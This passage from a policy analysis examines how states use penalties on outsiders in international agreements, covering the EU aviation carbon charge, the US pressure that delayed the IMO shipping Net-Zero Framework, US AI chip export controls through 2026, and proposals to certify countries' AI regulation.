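US airlines and their trade association sued in Britain, and the British court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. They argued that the EU was regulating other countries' airspace, and that the charge was a fuel tax prohibited by the EU's air transport agreement with the United States. On December 21, 2011, the court upheld the rule. It reasoned that the rule applied only to planes that used an EU airport, and that the EU could set conditions for using one even if part of the pollution occurred elsewhere. It also found that the charge was not a fuel tax, because what an airline owed depended on permit prices and on how many free permits it had, with no fixed link to the fuel it burned. The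 court added that the main treaty on civil aviation, the Chicago Convention, did not bind the EU because the EU itself had never joined it, although every member state had.

### From declarations to aircraft orders

The opposition began with joint declarations. In September 2011, more than 20 countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in New Delhi and called on the EU to leave foreign airlines out. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, endorsed their position in November.

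On February 6, 2012, China's aviation authority barred Chinese airlines from joining the scheme, or raising fares because of it, without government approval. Two weeks later, 23 countries signed a declaration in Moscow that listed possible countermeasures, such as extra charges on European airlines and a formal complaint at ICAO.

In March, Airbus and its parent company said that China was holding up orders for 45 planes, worth about $12 billion, because of the rule. The heads of Airbus and several European airlines and engine makers wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain, the four countries at the center of Airbus production, to warn of a trade conflict. The same month, India's aviation minister told parliament that Indian airlines would not give the EU their emissions data.

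Few airlines refused to comply. In May the Commission said that ten airlines, eight Chinese and two Indian, had failed to report their emissions, and that they produced less than 3 percent of the total.

American airlines complied under protest while Congress considered a bill that would let the transportation secretary forbid them to take part. The Senate passed it unanimously in September 2012, and President Obama signed it on November 27. His administration never had to use it, because the EU had already backed down.

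### The suspension, and what replaced the charge

On November 12, 2012, the EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, proposed to "stop the clock" for a year on flights between Europe and the rest of the world. She cited progress at ICAO, whose council had agreed three days earlier to set up a high-level group on a global measure. Flights within Europe stayed in the scheme, but they produced only about a quarter of the emissions the EU had planned to cover.

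In October 2013, the Commission tried to restore part of the charge by applying it only to the portion of each long flight inside European airspace. Britain, France and Germany opposed this. In March 2014, EU negotiators agreed to keep exempting long flights, and later that month China reportedly unblocked an order for 27 Airbus planes. A 2023 law extended the exemption through 2026.

ICAO adopted its global scheme, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), in 2016. CORSIA requires airlines to buy offsets, which are credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, only for emissions above a baseline, rather than a permit for every ton. The baseline for 2021–23 was the 2019 level, and the pandemic kept emissions below it, so airlines didn't have to buy any offsets. Since 2024 the baseline has been 85 percent of the 2019 level, so if airlines emit as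 much as they did in 2019, they must offset 15 percent of those emissions. Participation is voluntary until 2027, and China, India, Brazil and Russia stayed out of the voluntary phases. Offsets tend to be much cheaper than EU permits, and researchers have often found that the projects behind them cut emissions by less than the credits promise.

The threats were probably the main reason the EU retreated, although it never said so. The rule had survived in court, it cost passengers a few euros, and nearly every airline was complying. But during 2012 the cost to particular European companies rose, above all to Airbus. The three governments that resisted even a partial charge in 2013 were among the four whose leaders had received the Airbus letter.

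Hedegaard's explanation may still be partly true. The EU had long said it preferred a global measure, and ICAO had made little progress on one before the EU acted. The EU therefore got something from outsiders through the charge, though far less than it had wanted.

### A charge that no shipowner could avoid

The shipping dispute began inside the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for international shipping. Its 176 members have one vote each, and in 2023 they agreed to bring the industry's emissions to net zero by around 2050. Their plan, the Net-Zero Framework, would set two standards, tightening every year, for the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel releases per unit of energy. The framework would cover large ships, which produce 85 percent of the industry's emissions, according to *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026).

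According to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*, a ship's owner would pay $100 for each ton emitted between the stricter standard and the looser one, and $380 for each ton above the looser one. Suppose a ship emits 100 tons when the stricter standard allows 83 and the looser one allows 96, which is close to the IMO's plan for 2028. The owner would pay $100 on each of the 13 tons between the two standards and $380 on each of the last 4. The total would be $2,820, or about $28 per ton emitted, and it would grow as the standards tightened.

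Ships that beat the standards could sell credits to ships that missed them. The fees would go into a fund to reward the cleanest ships and help developing countries. One study cited by Dialogue Earth put the revenue at $11–12 billion a year between 2028 and 2030.

The framework would amend MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, and so would reach ships from every country. As Dialogue Earth explains, even a ship that trades with countries outside MARPOL has to comply, because otherwise it loses the safety certificate it needs for insurance and bank loans. This makes free-riding difficult, and a government that dislikes the charge has to block the rule, because staying out wouldn't protect its trade.

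The US government objected mainly to the fund. Zaritsky and Patrick argue that it is less bothered by a charge on shipping than by a tax it neither collects nor spends. They put the cost at about $15 per American a year by 2030, or roughly $5 billion nationwide. The United States is also the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas, and its officials want any rule to count that fuel toward compliance.

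### The threats and the October vote

The United States walked out of the IMO talks in April 2025 and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed the framework. The remaining delegations approved it in principle anyway. In August, the US Department of Energy's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025), issued by four members of President Trump's cabinet, called the framework a global carbon tax. Just before the October meeting, the administration listed the penalties it was considering, including visa restrictions, port fees, limits on port access and sanctions, according to *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* reports that American officials also threatened tariffs, especially against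 developing countries.

Some of the threats were personal. European officials told reporters that American officials had summoned negotiators to the US Embassy in London and warned that relatives could lose their visas (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025, *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*).

The meeting was supposed to adopt the framework formally. On its last day, October 17, Saudi Arabia called a vote on postponing the decision for a year.

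| | Favorable to the framework | Unfavorable | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: approve it in principle | 63 | 16 | 24 |
| October 2025: delay its adoption | 49 (against delay) | 57 (for delay) | 21 |

The motion needed 54 of the 106 votes cast, according to Lloyd's List, so it would have failed if four of its supporters had voted against it. China, India and Kenya, which had approved the framework in April, voted for delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained.

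Defeating the motion to delay would not have guaranteed adoption, which requires two-thirds of the votes. The April vote of 63 to 16 would have been enough, but the 49 countries that opposed delay in October were less than half of those voting.

### Why a private penalty works

A country that votes for a climate rule shares the benefit with the whole world, but it alone bears any penalty for its vote. A penalty can deter a yes vote even if it is smaller than the country's share of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the framework is worth $40 million a year to a small island state, and that the United States will impose $10 million a year in port fees and tariffs on it for voting yes, whether or not the rule passes. If the island's vote has a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome, voting yes is worth $4 million a year on average, which is less than the $10 million penalty.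 The island does better to abstain and hope that other countries pass the rule.

If enough countries reason this way, the rule fails even though most of them want it. They are free-riding on one another's votes, much as countries free-ride on one another's emissions cuts. Nordhaus's tariff is meant to overcome free-riding by penalizing countries that stay out of an agreement, but an opponent can also use tariffs to penalize countries that join.

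An outsider can also choose which members to pressure. In Hagen and Schneider's model, outsiders put the same tariff on every member, but in practice the United States could concentrate on governments that had little means of retaliating. Anita Mäkinen, a Finnish delegate, told Dialogue Earth that American lobbying focused on small island states and on the "big flag states" where shipowners register their vessels.

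Flag states matter because those with more than half of the world's merchant tonnage can also overturn a decision by objecting to it (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*). Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40 percent of that tonnage. All three have small economies, and if a country's ships pay extra fees in American ports, their owners have a good reason to register them elsewhere.

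Supporters of an agreement are safer from penalties when there are many of them. The United States can easily penalize five small countries, but penalizing 60, including most of Europe, would raise prices at home and invite retaliation. Each country that drops out makes the threat against the others more believable, which gives them more reason to leave too, the reverse of the ozone treaty's tipping point.

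Supporters could also compensate threatened countries, just as rich members of the ozone treaty paid poorer ones to comply. The framework's fund might have provided that compensation, but by October 2025 negotiators had not settled who would receive the money, so wavering governments had to weigh a fairly specific penalty against a vague promise.

### Did the threats decide the vote?

At least 14 of the 63 countries that had backed the framework in April did not vote against delay in October. In a statement, shipping researchers at University College London (UCL) took these changed votes as evidence that the American threats had worked (India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*, 2025). In a longer analysis, they called American and Saudi pressure central but said the full explanation was "difficult to decompose" (India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*).

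Part of the difficulty is that the two votes involved different countries. The number of delegations voting or abstaining rose from 103 to 127, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. Some of the votes for delay may therefore have come from governments that took no position in April.

Some governments also had concerns of their own. Dominica's representative worried that higher shipping costs would push up prices in Caribbean states that import much of what they consume, and Papua New Guinea's wanted to know how the fund would share its money. Tristan Smith, one of the UCL researchers, called such worries "very legitimate." His group estimated that the framework could raise the cost of transporting goods by around 5 percent in 2028 and by at least 20 percent by 2035. China is also unlikely to be intimidated, since it has often answered American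 trade measures with its own.

*IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (Argus, 2025) reports that delegates disagreed about the vote for delay. Some said it was really a vote against adoption, while others blamed "outside pressures" more than the text.

The threats were probably decisive, because the margin was so small that they had to account for only four or so of the changed votes. There is plenty of testimony that officials pressured far more governments than that. The EU countries, which were also targets, mostly held firm. They vote as a bloc on such matters, and the EU's market is large enough for it to retaliate.

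Later events also suggest that many countries had not changed their minds about the framework. In the week after the vote, many of the governments that had resisted adoption went back to negotiating its details. At the next regular meeting, in spring 2026, 59 countries accepted the framework as the basis for further work, according to UCL's account in World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*. Five of them had voted for delay in October, and ten had abstained or taken no position. Only two countries moved from opposing delay to opposing the framework. Governments risked little by supporting the framework that spring, however, because no binding decision was at stake.

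### When the talks resumed

The framework got through another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite an American push to weaken it (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). In November, Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, told an industry convention that the framework "cannot be adopted, will never be enforced." DiBella put its cost at $53 billion to $265 billion a year (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"*). That is far more than the fees are expected to raise, presumably because it includes the cost of cleaner fuel. DiBella wanted any alternative to have a single emissions target, voluntary compliance and no IMO fund.

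IMO members met again in London from November 30 to December 4, 2026. DiBella told the Financial Times about warning major flag states that backing the original proposal could have consequences worth "billions of dollars," according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026).

The IMO did not hold a vote this time. It had set aside the last day for resuming the session it adjourned in 2025, but gave that day to the regular committee instead. Its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work to implement the rules, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026).

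Members agreed on an outline for a new text, which moves toward the opponents' position. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. The rules would start with one standard instead of two, then split it into two at an unspecified date. Shipowners that missed the standard could invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq had suggested the investment option, and the single standard resembles one of DiBella's conditions.

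The rules would now take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Negotiators are due to discuss the new text in April 2027, and formal adoption could come that October at the earliest, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

The threats' effect in 2026 is harder to judge, because no country had to vote. Most members still supported the framework's basic design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The experience of 2025 probably made them less willing to put the framework to a vote, and negotiators then offered concessions to the opposing minority.

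Shipowners still face some carbon charges despite the delay. Since 2024 the EU has required permits for all ship emissions on voyages between its own ports and half of those on voyages to or from other countries. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants global rules to replace regional charges. Until the IMO adopts a charge, the EU has little reason to drop its own, so American exporters may avoid a global carbon charge but still pay a European one.

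## Access to AI chips as a reward and a penalty, 2022–2026

In the shipping dispute, the United States used access to its ports and markets as a threat. Since October 2022 it has also restricted access to advanced AI chips, the specialized processors that companies need in large numbers to train and run the most capable AI models. It has refused to let China have many of these chips and, for a few months in 2025, planned to ration them among most other countries according to how well those countries met American security conditions. These measures come closer than anything else in AI to a penalty on outsiders, but they served American security and commercial interests rather than enforcing a safety rule that members had agreed on and also had to follow.

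### Why chips can be withheld

No country makes the most advanced AI chips by itself. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of those. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. The chips also need special fast memory, nearly all of which comes from two South Korean companies and one American one.

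A few governments can cut off the supply of AI chips if they cooperate. The United States can do a good deal alone, because it claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology or equipment. For example, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may need an American license. The Netherlands and Japan added their own limits on exports of chipmaking machines in 2023.

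Withholding chips costs the seller money, unlike the small tariffs in Nordhaus's model, which make club members richer. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licenses to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. Losses this large give companies a strong reason to lobby against the controls, which the American government has loosened more than once.

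### The controls on China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced the first broad restrictions in October 2022. Exporters needed a license to send China advanced AI chips or the machines to make them. Nvidia then designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and a year later BIS tightened its limits to cover those too. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the purpose as restricting technology that China could use to modernize its military. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to the fast memory used in AI chips and to more chipmaking equipment.

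The United States never offered to lift the controls if China accepted a rule about AI. Some controlled chips have reached China despite the restrictions.

In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, with 25 percent going to the United States.

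BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions that January. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse export licenses for chips up to roughly the H200's level, but it now considers each application on its merits. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chip and that production for China won't take factory capacity away from them. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

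None of these conditions concerns how the buyer trains or tests its AI, so a Chinese laboratory with strict safety rules would get the same treatment as one with none. BIS wrote that the conditions were partly meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

### A graded system for everybody else

The closest thing to a club was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued on January 13, 2025, in its last week in office. It would have set terms for chip exports to nearly every country. The rule's opening text, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. Other countries have reason to fear those dangers too. But the administration also wanted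 to make sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails," according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The framework put countries into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, describes the top tier as 18 close allies and countries important to the chip industry, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The bottom tier held countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. All other countries were in the middle tier, so India, Israel and Switzerland were grouped with Yemen. The limits below are in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 often used as a unit of computing power.

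| Buyer | Limit | What the buyer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier country | None | Be one of the 18 |
| Middle-tier buyer, small order | About 1,700 | Notify BIS |
| Middle-tier country | About 50,000 through 2027 | Get licenses for larger orders |
| Middle-tier country with an agreement | About 100,000 | Align its export controls, energy and technology security policies with America's |
| Trusted middle-tier company | About 320,000 by the end of 2027 | Meet security standards and reduce supply ties to China |
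| Bottom-tier country | Practically none | No route upward |

A middle-tier government could double its country's limit by signing an agreement with the United States. Its companies could gain much more access to chips by applying for trusted status. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which would have had to make verifiable commitments on physical security and cybersecurity.

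The requirements also covered who owned the company and how it vetted its staff, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Four federal departments reviewed each application, looking closely at whether the applicant was reducing its dependence on Chinese suppliers. Harithas notes that reducing that dependence would have been expensive for companies whose data centers used cheap Chinese networking equipment.

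Chips sold to a trusted company did not count against the national limit. If a country signed an agreement and two of its companies won trusted status, its combined limit would rise from 50,000 H100s to 740,000 (100,000 for the country and 320,000 for each company). Most of the reward therefore depended on companies winning trusted status, though BIS strongly encouraged them to provide an assurance from their government.

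Like the EU's carbon charge, and unlike Nordhaus's all-or-nothing tariff, this design rewarded partial effort. But it offered no way into the top tier, whereas any country that adopts the carbon price becomes a full member of Nordhaus's club. Harithas compares the design to a train on which a coach passenger can upgrade to business class but never to first. Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy, were left in the middle tier.

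The limits would also have become tighter in practice. Harithas calculates that the 50,000 H100s were equal in computing power to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,000 of its GB300s. A country held to that amount until the end of 2027 would have fallen behind the top tier, which could buy as much as it liked. According to Harithas, the purpose was to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the leading models.

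Companies based in top-tier countries could get a trusted status that let them build data centers in the middle tier. Some of the conditions would suit a safety agreement. Companies had to protect the weights of their models (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) against theft, and tell the authorities when they trained an advanced model. They also had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries, and American companies had to keep half of theirs at home. These location rules determined where AI development could happen but did nothing to make it safer. The United States wrote the conditions and judged who had met them, but accepted no limit on its own training of AI models.

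### Why the framework was withdrawn

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the framework. A few days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. It also promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

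Both the sellers (industry) and the intended buyers (American partners and allies) had objected, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Harithas warned in February 2025 that middle-tier countries might band together to build modest AI systems of their own and slowly reduce their dependence on the United States, rather than move up a tier or turn to China. He also argued that telling countries they were not allowed to try to lead in AI would cause more resentment than the fact that few of them were likely to succeed.

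Because the limits were never enforced, nobody knows how many countries would have accepted the conditions. The protests show that ranking countries can cause trouble before anyone is denied a chip. The incentive might still have worked, since the countries that complained loudest may have been the ones that wanted the chips most.

### Deals with the Gulf and an export program

The Trump administration bargained with countries one at a time. During the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

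By Harithas's conversion, 35,000 GB300s have about as much computing power as 132,000 H100s. The Biden framework would have allowed a trusted company about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Each company therefore received somewhat more than it would have under that framework, but through a separate decision that other countries couldn't count on getting. Both governments had also promised very large investments in the United States.

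G42 is probably the best example of chip access changing what an outsider does. In late 2023, before the framework existed, its chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both sides. It later sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 changed its suppliers and business partners, but it did not have to accept a limit on how it developed AI.

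In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centers, models and software for foreign customers, and the government can help with financing. The program is meant to get other countries to use American technology instead of Chinese technology, so it rewards them for choosing American suppliers.

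### Pax Silica

The United States has also built a coalition called Pax Silica around the AI supply chain. It began in December 2025 with a small group that included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore. Members declare that they will reduce risky dependence on single suppliers, cooperate on everything from minerals to data centers, and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern.

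The coalition grew quickly. By June 2026 it was due to reach 24 members, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cited the Financial Times. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were about to. France, among the strongest critics, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe." Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, attended that month's summit without signing, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026).

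The declaration is not legally binding, so joining it required little of members. In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries signed another declaration, on protecting AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

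Pax Silica members get a chance at joint projects and investment, but no guarantee of chips. On November 16, 2026, the day the press reported the new declaration, the United States announced that exporters would need licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore, a founding member. A climate club that imposed tariffs on its own founding members would have trouble recruiting others. Pax Silica resembles the G7's Climate Club more than the one Nordhaus proposed, since it requires little of its members and withholds little from outsiders.

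### The rules in December 2026

The November rule took effect on November 19 and formally removed most of the Biden framework. Its main target is remote access to chips. BIS had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips it could not buy, as long as they were in another country. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

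| Destination or user | American requirement | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers in China, chips up to about the H200's level | License, decided case by case | January 2026 |
| Buyers in China, more powerful chips | License, normally refused | October 2022, later tightened |
| Foreign branches of Chinese companies | License, normally refused | November 2023 |
| Data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | License | November 2026 |
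| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | License, unless the buyer is American | November 2026 |

The restriction on foreign branches stayed in force after the Biden framework was withdrawn, though exporters were unsure of this until BIS issued guidance in May 2026 (Wise, Leonard and Young, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to get a license, so the effect of the remote-access rule was not yet visible in early December.

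BIS chose the five countries in the last row because it considered chips sent there more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. But an American company's data center in Malaysia can still get chips without a license if the exporter files monthly reports, while a Malaysian company needs a license. The exemption may partly reflect greater trust in American companies, but it also gives them an advantage over local competitors.

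The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate violations. It might restrict imports from them, impose new license rules or blacklist companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Import restrictions could affect a country's exports of clothing or furniture, much as Nordhaus's flat tariff would. But the country would avoid them by helping to enforce American policy toward China, rather than by accepting limits that the United States also accepted.

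BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep sensitive American technology from being used in ways that threaten national security. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule aims to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. Some proposed treaties would use chips to enforce a common safety rule, but the American controls treat countries mainly according to their relations with Washington and Beijing.

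### China's retaliation

China responded by restricting exports of materials that other countries can't easily replace. On December 3, 2024, the day after the United States announced new chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. In April 2025, during a tariff war, it began requiring licenses to export seven of the rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

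The dispute escalated that autumn. In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, which affected many Chinese subsidiaries. On October 9 China added five more rare earths to its list and claimed authority over foreign-made products that contained even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. This claim copied the American approach to chips made abroad. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

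Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce on October 30. China suspended the October measures for a year, but not the licenses it had introduced in April. The United States suspended its new ownership rule from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

Retaliation won China a concession within weeks, but the main chip controls stayed in force. It may also have helped bring about the H200 decision in December, though Nvidia had been lobbying for sales too. In Hagen and Schneider's model, outsiders retaliate with a tariff at the same rate as the club's. China instead cut off supplies of a different product, where its position was strongest. A country with no such product would have had to accept the American rule or look for another supplier.

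### Chinese chips as a substitute

China has also tried to depend less on American chips. After the United States allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In October Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

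The Chinese government turned down chips that its own companies wanted, which is unusual for the target of a penalty. It presumably did so to guarantee customers for domestic chipmakers and to limit the damage from a future American cutoff. Better access to American chips is worth little to a government that has decided not to depend on them.

China's own production of AI chips was still small in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Each of these chips was weaker than Nvidia's best, and the two Gulf companies' licenses alone covered 70,000 Nvidia GB300s. Harithas judged in early 2025 that Huawei was at least one or two generations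 behind in chip performance and manufacturing.

The controls encourage this investment because Huawei can pick up sales that Nvidia loses in China. The controls may therefore slow China's AI companies now but leave the United States with less to withhold later. The timing depends mostly on chipmaking machines, which remain the hardest part of the supply chain to copy.

### How other countries aligned

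Few other countries have openly turned to China for chips. Many countries that the Biden framework would have placed in its middle tier, including India and Greece, later joined Pax Silica. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips from its territory. It had a growing data center industry to protect, which according to Harithas was on course to be the world's third largest by 2026.

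Malaysia was on the list of five countries in November 2026 despite its cooperation. Its government might reasonably ask what it would gain by cooperating further. The United States has changed the terms of access often enough that a country can meet one administration's conditions and then face different ones under the next. Under the Biden framework, the United States at least published what a country would gain from each step.

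Third countries have so far mostly accepted American terms where they could. This is weak evidence about whether they would accept a burdensome safety rule for the same reward, because signing a nonbinding declaration or replacing some Chinese equipment is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a line of AI development.

### Models anyone can download

A country that can't buy enough chips to train a leading model may still be able to use one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained weights, so anyone can download and run them, and nobody can withdraw access afterward. The Biden framework restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. Harithas thought the framework might push middle-tier countries toward open models and make China, the most prolific developer of such models, the leader of a rival system.

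Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), estimates that the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

By these measures, an outsider that loses access to the best American models falls back by a few months. The loss may be larger for work that benchmarks measure badly, and companies may have stronger models they haven't released. Chinese developers might have caught up entirely without the chip controls, so the small gap isn't proof that the controls failed.

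Denying others a particular AI capability gives only a temporary advantage, though even a few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where a government may want to find the flaws in its own systems before an attacker does. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, models what happens as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. Once one developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more actors find it worth acquiring.

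Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce at first and that the cost halves every year. A government that values the capability at $100 million will pay to reproduce it after four years, when the cost has fallen to $62.5 million. A smaller group that values it at $10 million will pay after seven. If developers release an open-weight model with the same capability, both can have it almost immediately.

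A government that downloads a model still needs chips, however. It can run a copy for a few officials on a small number of processors, but it needs a large data center to serve millions of people, run thousands of AI agents at once, or train the next model. Restrictions on chips still limit how much an outsider can do with AI, even when it has a model nearly as good as the best.

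## Proposals for AI agreements that exclude non-members

The United States has used access to AI chips mainly to serve its own security and commercial interests. Several researchers have proposed using access to chips, models or markets to enforce safety rules that members would also have to follow. Their proposals differ in what outsiders would lose and in whether a country such as China could join by accepting the rules.

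### Banning imports from uncertified countries

The proposal closest to a climate club relies on import restrictions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose AI regulation meets a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting advanced chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

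To earn certification, a government would have to license the training of very capable models, the companies that train them, and large data centers. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds of 10²⁴ computing operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data center. A data center could lose its license for serving an unlicensed company. The rules would not cover AI that a government builds for its own military or intelligence agencies.

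The organization would judge governments and leave national regulators to inspect companies, partly to protect secrets. Foreign inspectors who learned how a leading laboratory trains its models could take that knowledge home. A small country could ask the organization to inspect its companies, which would be cheaper than building its own regulator.

Aviation and finance offer precedents for certifying countries in this way. The United States can bar a country's airlines if its government doesn't enforce the safety standards of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries that comply with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

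Like Nordhaus's tariff, the import ban would depend on the country rather than the product, so a careful AI company in an uncertified country would lose customers in member countries just as a careless one would. But a ban, unlike a tariff, raises no revenue, and members would give up goods they wanted to buy, so carrying out the threat would hurt them too. Their own AI companies, however, would be protected from less regulated rivals, which might make the threat more believable, as it did under the ozone treaty.

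Customs officers would have trouble enforcing the ban, because a car carries no trace of the AI model that helped design it. The ozone treaty's members had the same problem with electronics. Trager and colleagues point to the paper trails used to track certified wood from forest to shop, and to techniques for marking digital files. These methods would work better for a chatbot or a translation service than for a car with parts from hundreds of suppliers. Members could limit the ban to AI services, but that would put little pressure on a country that exports few of them.

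Members might also free-ride on one another's enforcement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting the ban on one uncertified country would be worth $1 billion a year to a member, and that its access to the other members' markets is worth $20 billion. If enforcement is optional, the member gains by lifting its ban while the others keep theirs. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Lifting the ban would then cost the member $20 billion, so it would keep the ban. But a few large departures could lead more members to leave, because each departure makes certification worth less to those that remain.

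In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack include the import ban among the certification standards and suggest that a few major players could start the system.

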